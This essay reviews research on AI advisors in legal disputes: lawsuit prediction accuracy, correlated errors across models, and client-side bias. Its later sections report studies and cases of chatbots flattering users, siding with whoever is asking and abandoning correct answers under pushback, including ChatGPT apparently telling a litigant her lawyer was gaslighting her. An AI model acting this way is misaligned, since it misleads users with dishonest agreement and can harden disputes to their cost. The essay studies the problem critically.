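People may also agree on the facts but disagree about which rule ought to apply. A worker might ask a tribunal to extend an old protection to a new kind of job. Past judgments are less useful for predicting the tribunal's decision in such a case, because the worker is asking it to go beyond them.

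A common forecast should therefore help more with a tax dispute where both sides accept the accounts than with a family quarrel about who promised what. Legal AI companies seem to have started with the easier kind. Blue J, for example, a Toronto company that Niblett co-founded, began with forecasts for tax and employment law. Many workplace grievances fall in between, because they involve both a legal test and a disagreement about what happened.

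### How well AI can predict lawsuits

Many published accuracy figures are too high because the text used for testing reveals part of the outcome. Researchers usually have the judgment but not the papers the parties filed beforehand, and judges select and describe the facts to explain a decision they have already made. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals.

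They gave several models a short summary of the facts and a description of each claim, and asked whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. They scored the models from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight. The best model scored 0.62. DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. Legal experts who saw the same summaries scored about 0.51.

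Watson and colleagues then trained a model on only 200 phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". It scored 0.56, higher than the experts. Removing those phrases before training barely lowered the full model's score, which was still 0.62, so they conclude that it had also learned something useful about the claims. This is plausible, but other clues probably remained. An AI system had chosen the 200 phrases, and when a law professor checked a sample of 30, the two agreed on only 53 percent.

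Newer general-purpose models have not clearly solved the problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model predicted 18 correctly with a simple prompt and 17 with detailed legal guidance. Always predicting a violation would also have been right 17 times. The test may overstate the model's ability, because the facts came from the judgments and some of the rulings may have been in its training data.

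A better test uses cases decided after the model was trained. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case in the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The models got some things surprisingly right, but much of their success in predicting individual justices came from the justices' usual ideological positions. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Stronger models released since then may do better.

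People who use different products may still receive similar forecasts. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test of three legal AI products on the same papers from one pending case. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the lower court's decision, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. However, the test covered only that case and ran each product once.

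Specialised models can predict Supreme Court decisions well. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained one on fifteen years of the Court's cases. In the term that began in October 2024, it predicted 82 percent of case outcomes correctly, compared with 76 percent for a crowd of human forecasters, although the crowd was better at predicting individual votes. The model is also well calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which it assigns a 75 percent probability happen about 75 percent of the time. Calibration matters more for settlement than predicting the winner, because the two sides bargain over the probability. But few disputes resemble a Supreme Court case. The public knows a great deal about the nine justices, and the model used transcripts of oral arguments, which take place much later than most settlement talks.

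Lera and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary lawsuits. They collected 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. For each document, their model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the court record up to that point. It compared the case with similar earlier ones and took account of the judge and the law firms. They trained the model on the older cases and tested it on the newer ones.

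The model was right for 61 percent of documents, compared with 45 percent for always predicting a settlement. When the model gave either a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a prediction.

These figures can't be used directly in the bargaining model. A person considering an offer needs to know their chance of winning if the case doesn't settle, while Lera and colleagues treat settlement as one of the outcomes to predict. Their data also count some settlements as losses for the plaintiff, because the court record shows only a dismissal. Still, the results suggest that near-perfect forecasts like those in Gans's model are available for only a small share of lawsuits.

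More information helped least in the most uncertain cases. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler one that used only basic facts, such as the type of case and the parties. In the clearest cases where the two models disagreed, the full model was right 90 percent of the time and the simpler one 2 percent. In the most uncertain cases, they did about equally well. The researchers also found that forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on, after accounting for how long it lasted. In the most uncertain cases, the law may be unclear, or the record may lack the facts that matter.

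The clearest cases often end without a settlement. Only about a quarter of the documents in the most predictable group came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate levels of uncertainty. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases end because a defendant never responds or a judge dismisses a weak claim. A common forecast can probably help most in moderately predictable cases, where the record helps predict the outcome and both sides are still contesting the case.

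## The view that shared advisors fail together

Two sides that believe the same forecast can settle even when it is wrong. The second view of AI advisors starts from this possibility and draws on research into monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In the usual AI example, every employer uses the same hiring software, so if it misjudges an applicant for one employer, it may do so for all of them.

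### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate on average, but the human evaluators make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

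Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. One of the ranking models in the paper then gives these average values for the person a firm hires:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
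| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8 on average, less than the 62.1 each would get if both kept their own evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire, who is then always the algorithm's second choice. A good candidate whom the algorithm ranked last has no chance, whereas an independent evaluator would sometimes spot that candidate.

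Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and still has this effect. The losses in their examples are small, about 4 percent in one case and well under 1 percent in another with three firms. In one standard ranking model, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain by using it.

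Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) say the gap in the 2021 paper is modest and appears only under particular conditions. They also point out that human evaluators share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets the paper models.

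### What carries over to a dispute

The mechanism in the hiring model does not apply to a lawsuit. Two firms hiring from one pool benefit from noticing different candidates, but the two sides of a lawsuit have to agree on one payment to settle. Independent errors can prevent that agreement, as in Priest and Klein's model, while a shared error only changes the amount they agree on.

Suppose both sides of the $100,000 case believe the plaintiff's chance of winning is 0.5, but the true chance is 0.3. They settle at $50,000. With an accurate forecast they would have settled at $30,000, so the defendant overpays by $20,000. The defendant would have done better at trial, which would have cost $40,000 on average, including $10,000 in legal costs. The plaintiff receives $50,000 instead of the average $20,000 from a trial. Together they still save $20,000 in legal costs by settling. The shared error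 moves money from one side to the other without making the pair poorer, whereas in the hiring example the firms lose value that nobody gains.

If only the plaintiff had made this mistake, the defendant would have put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.3. The two sides would be $20,000 apart, just close enough to settle, and they would agree on $40,000, halving the overpayment. If the gap were slightly larger, they would go to trial, where the defendant would win 70 percent of the time. Disagreement is expensive, but it sometimes leads to a trial where a judge can correct the mistaken forecast.

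The larger concern is that shared errors add up over many cases. If a model overrates the plaintiff by 20 points in 1,000 disputes like this one, defendants overpay by $20 million in total. If the errors were just as large but equally likely to favour either side, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be less than $1 million in either direction. Any one person could still lose $20,000, but the losses would not keep falling on the same kind of party. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people or groups get the same result from every system, and warns that this could entrench their exclusion. A model that underrated claims by domestic workers, for example, would lower their settlements in every such dispute. Anyone who discovered the error could also exploit it.

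Gaps in training data could cause such an error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses models that learn from the same sample. Suppose one in every thousand past cases is of a certain kind, and every model learns from the same 1,000 cases, drawn at random. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample contains no case of that kind, and then all the models may get such cases wrong. Training more models on the same sample doesn't help, though it can when the error comes from randomness in training. With 5,000 cases, the chance of having none of that kind falls below 1 percent. Most disputes settle without a published judgment, so some kinds of claim are probably rare in every model's training data.

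Posner and Saran (2026) give an example in *Judge AI* of a model misjudging what courts do. They used an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the man seemed sympathetic, and they considered sympathy legally irrelevant. When precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one.

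Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18, or 72 percent, for both defendants. This is 32 points too high for the sympathetic defendant and 28 points too low for the other. If both sides relied on GPT-4o, they would both underrate the sympathetic defendant's chances by 32 points. But only a few judges saw each version of the case, so the true errors could be quite different.

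### How alike the models' errors are

Consulting different chatbots protects against shared errors only if the chatbots make different mistakes. Spiro (2026) tested whether they do in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each estimated the probability of a yes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The average was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

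The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. If two people give a fair coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, their errors by this measure are identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. The relevant error for a settlement is the forecast's distance from the true chance, which nobody can observe in a single case.

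Average errors over many questions are more informative, because the luck in individual outcomes tends to cancel. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. An equal overestimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning a $100,000 case would add $7,000 to $14,000 to the settlement. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that every model it tested also erred in the same direction, predicting that scientific advances would come later than they did, with median errors from four months to more than two years.

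Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards those of the models, but no more than one would expect from people learning more about the outcome. This is weak evidence that no errors spread, because the test had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The users were also expert forecasters who beat all three models, so they had less reason to defer to a chatbot than someone facing their first lawsuit.

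*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, four versions of Claude and two of Qwen, on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 for those resolved after mid-2025. Most of the increase came from the Claude models, which gave similarly cautious forecasts when they could no longer rely on memory. A pending lawsuit is more like the later questions, since no model can have learned its outcome. Squared errors also depend partly on how each question turned out, which is the same for every model, so these figures too may overstate the similarity.

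Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a different measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They analysed two large collections of test results:

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models erred | 60% | 42% |
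| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Switching between accurate models may therefore offer less protection against the mistakes they still make.

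*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much a user gains by asking several models. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. On one set of 1,000 items, their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. A litigant who gets the same answer from several chatbots should therefore be only a little more confident than after the first.

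### Shared mistakes or hard questions

Models can also fail together because a question is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that estimates of monoculture depend on what we assume independent models would do. Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study, and Raghavan co-wrote the original hiring paper. The 2025 study assumed that independent models would choose at random among the wrong answers. But independent models may make the same mistakes, just as two students who have never met may both get the easy questions right and fall for the same trick question.

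Jo and colleagues reanalysed the multiple-choice data with a statistical method from educational testing that gives each answer its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

This does not show that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the method counts the question as hard. Jo and colleagues saw almost no sign of excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models in the smaller collection. It appeared once they added models from other companies, which did badly on different questions. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They conclude that some monoculture remains in the larger collection, because its models group more closely by developer than by what they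 are good at. They cannot tell whether the models in the smaller collection are independent or so alike that the method misses their excess agreement.

Kohli avoided part of this problem by measuring each item's difficulty from how much the 100 people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 percent of the gap between 72 and 94 percent, or 14 percent with finer categories. This is better evidence that models share mistakes beyond those caused by difficulty, though the measure may still miss whatever makes a question hard for models but not for people.

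The correlation between models' errors also depends on which models are compared, so no single figure can describe how alike "AI models" are. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Spiro found a correlation of 0.74 for older versions of Claude and Gemini, using different tasks and a different measure.

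The cause of a shared error matters when comparing AI with human lawyers, though it makes no difference to the payment when two people settle a lawsuit. If almost everyone misreads a case, two lawyers would probably misprice it too, and AI adds no new problem. Spiro found some support for this. The topics on which Metaculus users were most biased before ChatGPT's launch were largely those on which the models were most biased, although there were only five topics. But people probably err less alike than models do. Kohli calculated that human annotators provided the equivalent of four to six independent votes on the same tasks, compared with about two for the models.

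None of these correlation measurements used ordinary lawsuits. A better test would give several models and several lawyers the same files from decided cases, then compare their average errors for each kind of claim. Until someone does this, we can reasonably expect substantial shared errors between AI advisors, but the measured correlations are a poor guide to how much money would change hands.

Besides using different models, another possible remedy is to average several estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring by firms that each had an independent estimate of every candidate. The firms made the best hires when they all used the average of those estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own, and worse still when they all relied on a single estimate of ordinary accuracy. Averaging should suit disputes even better, because both sides could see the same, more accurate figure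 without reopening the forecast gap. But it helps little if the models make similar errors. At the average correlation Kohli found, averaging even an unlimited number of models would help only as much as averaging about 2.6 independent ones. Adding a lawyer's estimate or the actual win rate for similar claims would probably help more than asking another chatbot.

### When the judge uses the same model

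Posner and Saran note that some judges and arbitrators have begun to use general-purpose models for legal analysis. If the judge relies on the same model as the two sides, the model's forecast of the ruling can come true because the judge followed the model, even if its legal analysis is wrong.

Suppose judges working alone would find for the plaintiff in 30 percent of a certain kind of case. A model's interpretation of the law is too generous to plaintiffs, so it predicts that they will win 50 percent. If all the judges follow that model's advice, plaintiffs will win 50 percent, and anyone comparing the forecasts with the verdicts will find no error. If only half of the judges follow it, plaintiffs will win 40 percent, and the forecast will seem 10 points too high instead of 20.

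A $50,000 settlement is then sensible for the defendant, who could expect to lose $60,000 at trial, including costs. Neither side has been misled about what the court will do, because the court's decisions now reflect the model's misreading of the law, but the defendant still pays for that misreading.

This assumes that the model decides cases the way it predicts they will go, which GPT-4o did not do. As the judge in Posner and Saran's experiment, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction in all 25 runs when precedent supported it, although it had predicted that only 18 of 25 human judges would. In a court that followed GPT-4o, that prediction would be wrong. The two sides would get a better forecast by asking the model how it would decide the case.

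A judge who uses a different model could also miss part of the error. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models chose it. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. By analogy, a court using a similar model would sometimes confirm the mistakes of the parties' advisors.

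GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the human judges did, which some people would call better judging. Posner and Saran are sceptical, because law students in the same experiment also followed precedent, and few people think students make better judges than experienced professionals. They repeated the test 14 times with various settings and models, including some from Google and Meta, and in 12 of the repeats the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. If courts adopted such models, sympathetic defendants might lose more often, and a forecast that had underrated their chances would begin to look accurate.

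Detecting the error requires a standard that did not come from the model. For example, judges could decide a random sample of cases without AI and compare the results with those of AI-assisted courts. Ordinary verdicts may be of little help even when judges don't use AI, because so few disputes reach trial. If only ten cases of this kind did, and plaintiffs won three instead of the predicted five, that would be weak evidence of an error, because plaintiffs would win three or fewer about one time in six even if the forecast were correct.

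## The view that each advisor hardens its own client

The two sides share errors only if they receive roughly the same forecast. On the third view, they receive different forecasts because each advisor shifts its forecast towards its client, which can happen even when both sides use the same model. The size of this shift is called client-side bias. Suppose an impartial reader of the $100,000 case would put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.5, and each side's advisor has a client-side bias of 15 percentage points. The plaintiff's advisor then puts that chance at 0.65 and the defendant's puts it at 0.35. The two sides' estimates of the expected award differ by $30,000, more than the $20,000 they would save by settling, so they go to trial.

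News reports from 2026 describe chatbots inflaming family disputes. In Deccan Chronicle's *Vadodara Couple's Marital Dispute Takes AI Turn, Divorce Suggested* (2026), a teacher in India allegedly recorded arguments at home and sought a divorce after following an AI system's suggestions. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, covers a report warning that litigants' AI tools could undermine efforts to calm family conflicts. The Family Mediation Council has told separating couples not to rely on AI to make decisions about divorce, according to Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*. Stenlund (2026), in *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that more Americans are asking chatbots about divorce and custody, and that family lawyers complain that bad legal arguments raise their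 clients' bills.

These reports show that people use chatbots in this way, but not how often doing so makes a quarrel worse. Lawyers, mediators and helplines mostly see disputes that have already gone badly, and lawyers and mediators also compete with chatbots for work.

### Why one model can give two answers

The simplest reason is that the two people tell the AI different stories. A good lawyer would question the client's story before relying on it. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models do the same. It compares what the client believed with what the court found in 461 Chinese and American cases. In an average case, the client's version was wrong or incomplete on 69 percent of the facts. An AI system played the client, and the model being tested had up to ten turns to ask questions before it wrote a legal memo.

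GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models but scored only 0.56 out of 1 for interpreting the facts correctly and resolving the legal issues. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95 percent of the facts and invented nothing. But the memo adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first establishing whether a contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. Models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little than with clients who challenged them, so the people who rely on a chatbot most may get the worst advice.

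Zhang and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or approve of its user more than the facts warrant. Poor interviewing could produce many of the same errors. Telling the two apart would also require seeing what the model wrote for the opposing party, which the benchmark does not include.

A model may also slant its answer to suit the user's role, which a message such as "my landlord kept my deposit" reveals. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions for a judge, a prosecutor, lawyers on each side, or nobody in particular. Three people with Swiss legal training then rated the summaries of ten cases. They rated every summary that OpenAI's o1 wrote for defence lawyers as favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those it wrote for prosecutors.

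Automated scoring of all 200 cases found much smaller differences. Summaries for defence lawyers included favourable facts only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, and summaries written for no particular reader favoured the defence slightly more. Because the prompts for defence lawyers also asked for arguments that supported the client, the experiment shows that models can argue for a side on request. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model could infer the user's role from earlier conversations and slant its answers without being asked, but they did not test this.

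The third reason is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

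There may be a limit to how much agreement people reward. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In discussions of public policy with 200 people, the accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, but neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one. A company may therefore gain little by making its chatbot more agreeable, but could annoy users by making it less so.

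### Partial stories and flattery

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes a disability dispute that Graciela Dela Torre settled with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer refused to reopen the settlement because she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted, to reopen the case. Dozens of other filings followed. Nippon has since sued OpenAI, and much of this account comes from its complaint. The company has an interest in blaming the chatbot.

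If the account is accurate, ChatGPT's answer went beyond anything in the letter. The Stanford post argues that a system's answer should change with the legally relevant facts, not with the conclusion the user hopes for. In practice the two are hard to separate, because people reveal their hopes while describing the facts. If a plaintiff leaves out a damaging email and the model's forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the increase may be reasonable given the information provided.

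Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by changing whose opinion the model reads. They ask the model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a prediction from an unnamed third party, and with the same prediction from the user. Suppose a model puts the plaintiff's chance at 0.5 from the documents alone, at 0.6 when a third party expects the plaintiff to win, and at 0.7 when the user does. The rise from 0.5 to 0.6 may be a reasonable response to another person's view, but the further rise to 0.7 is sycophancy, because the user's prediction is no better evidence than the third party's.

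Atwell and colleagues found such shifts in several models on three kinds of task, including predicting how negotiations and other conversations would end. Their method may understate sycophancy, because someone who mentions only one outside opinion probably shares it. They also point out that sycophancy can accidentally improve a forecast if the model normally underreacts to evidence.

A model can widen the forecast gap without flattering anyone if it doesn't account for having only one side's story. Suppose half of the plaintiffs with a certain kind of claim would win at trial. Nine in ten of those who would win can tell a convincing story, and so can seven in ten of those who would lose, because they leave out the bad parts. By Bayes' rule, a convincing story should raise the estimate of the plaintiff's chance only from 0.5 to 0.56. If the same is true of defendants, a defendant with a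 convincing story should be told that the plaintiff's chance is 0.44. That gap is worth $12,500 in the $100,000 case, so the two sides can still settle.

A model that assumed only two in ten losers could tell such a story would give the plaintiff an estimate of 0.82 and the defendant an estimate of 0.18, a gap worth about $64,000. Atwell and colleagues' test would not detect this problem, because the model would give the same estimates if a stranger had told the story.

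The remedy depends on why the forecasts differ. If each side left something out, exchanging documents should bring the forecasts closer together. If the cause is sycophancy, both sides could upload the same complete file and still get different forecasts.

### The same conflict from both sides

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested models that had both sides of a dispute. They wrote 60 disputes, over issues such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritance and child custody, and described each from both parties' points of view. Every prompt included both accounts in full and asked the model which party it would side with. Between versions of the same dispute, only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so a model that judged the content alone would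 back the same party whichever one was the user.

Labelling an account as the user's own raised GPT-4.1's log odds of siding with it by 9.3 on average. In a dispute that the model would otherwise consider evenly balanced, that is enough to raise the probability of siding with a party from about 1 percent to 99 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the increase was 16.1. GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of disputes.

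Both models are now old, and the prompt required a one-word answer, which forces a model to choose even with little basis. Asking for the chance of winning instead might show a much smaller shift. Still, the experiment is good evidence that giving a model the complete file does not by itself make it impartial.

Instructions did not reliably remove the bias. Qwen still strongly favoured the user when told to ignore which party was asking, while GPT-4.1 began to favour the other party when told not to be sycophantic. Replacing the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", worked better, because a model cannot favour the party who is asking if it cannot tell which one that is. Someone in a real dispute could do the same, but would have to write the other side's account fairly.

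People usually tell an AI advisor only their own side of a dispute. Naveed and Fain tested this situation with 1,591 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Each pair described one conflict from opposite sides. The table shows how often each version of GPT-5.4-mini found neither narrator in the wrong.

| Version | Cleared both parties | Number of conflicts |
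|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 309 |
| No special instructions | 24.6% | 392 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 40.7% | 648 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 62.7% | 998 |

Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, since two people can quarrel without either behaving badly, and each post gives only one side. But all four versions received the same posts, so the 43-point difference between the objective and strongly sycophantic versions came from their instructions. A company could therefore make its chatbot considerably more biased toward the user by telling it to support them, without changing the model.

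The ordinary version was much closer to the objective one, but still cleared both parties in a quarter of the conflicts. It was more sycophantic on other measures. In a separate set of personal questions and posts, it accepted the user's framing 50 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the objective version. That framing may affect who a person blames as much as the final verdict does.

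Judging who behaved badly is different from forecasting what a court will do. No known study measures how far one model's forecasts differ when a plaintiff and a defendant ask it about the same lawsuit. This is a serious omission because the third view depends on the size of that gap. If the labels moved each side's forecast by only 3 points, the gap would be worth $6,000 in the $100,000 case and would rarely prevent a settlement. A shift of 15 points on each side often would.

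Such a study would not be difficult. Researchers could give a model the file from the motorcycle case twice, once as the plaintiff and once as the defendant, and compare the gap between its predicted awards with the $14,527 gap between human participants. They could then let each side describe the accident in its own words, to see how much one-sided accounts add to the gap. A less famous case would be better, since the model may have read about the judge's award. The Stanford post suggests also changing a fact that should matter, such as whether someone signed a release, because matching answers are no use to either side if the model gives them by ignoring the facts.

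### What agreement does to the client

An advisor's bias toward its client affects a negotiation only if the client believes the advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

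Afterwards, they rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares the sycophantic group's ratings with the other group's on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
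| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, which are the better guide to actual disputes. In both experiments, people also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher for quality and trusted the model more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people to the version in *Science*, which has the same title. They told some participants that an AI system had written the reply and others that a person had, but this did not significantly change the effects. Labeling advice as AI-written would probably not protect people from flattery.

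One possible explanation is that sycophantic replies mention the other party and their point of view less often, as Cheng and colleagues found. In the motorcycle experiments, facing the weaknesses in their own case helped people settle, but an advisor like this does not make clients do that.

It is less clear whether flattery makes people more stubborn than they would have been without advice. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the comparison group read a reply that took the other side, so part of the difference between the groups could come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

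Two other results point the same way. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those who talked to one that challenged them, but not significantly more than those who talked to a neutral one. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants' confidence fell in 14 percent of conversations with the objective version and 4 percent of those with the ordinary one, although average changes in confidence did not differ significantly.

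This suggests that an agreeable advisor may do much of its harm by failing to correct its client. A plaintiff who starts out putting the chance of winning at 0.7 would still put it at 0.7 afterwards, when a frank lawyer might have lowered it to 0.5. Whether AI makes settlement harder depends on whom the plaintiff would otherwise have asked. It would do little harm to someone who would otherwise have consulted a loyal friend or nobody. However, none of these experiments gave both parties an AI advisor or had participants negotiate with the other party afterwards.

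### How often it happens in ordinary use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations. The company sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. After removing repeat users, it found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used an automated classifier to check these for signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise and unwillingness to disagree.

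It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Claude commonly agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The overall rate is encouraging, but the higher rate is for the conversations closest to a family quarrel.

Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18 percent in conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent in those where they didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships, in 21 percent of conversations compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, while others added a lot of one-sided detail. Conversations that invite pushback may differ in other ways too, so the pushback may not explain the whole difference in sycophancy.

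Naveed and Fain's experiment supports the idea that pressure matters. They asked their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini factual questions, then repeatedly challenged the answers and pushed for a wrong or alternative one. By the end, the objective version was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 percent. On a test without pressure, all four scored between 53 and 54 percent. So a model could give a litigant a sound first forecast and abandon it after a few objections, and the litigant would probably remember the last answer.

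Anthropic's figures come from users who were not a representative sample of the public. The classifier was itself a Claude model, so it may have missed forms of flattery that it is prone to itself. It also assessed only the conversation, and without hearing the other side, nobody could tell whether an answer that seemed balanced contained a forecast that was 10 points too high.

### Can developers remove it?

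The main reply to the third view is that developers can fix sycophancy. Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people had pushed back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's guidelines. Claude Opus 4.7, trained partly on this material, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved in other areas too.

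Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, which makes it harder for a model to change course. It does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because much else changed between the earlier models and the new ones. But the improvement matters more to someone in a dispute than its cause does. Atwell and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by training models to keep their probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule.

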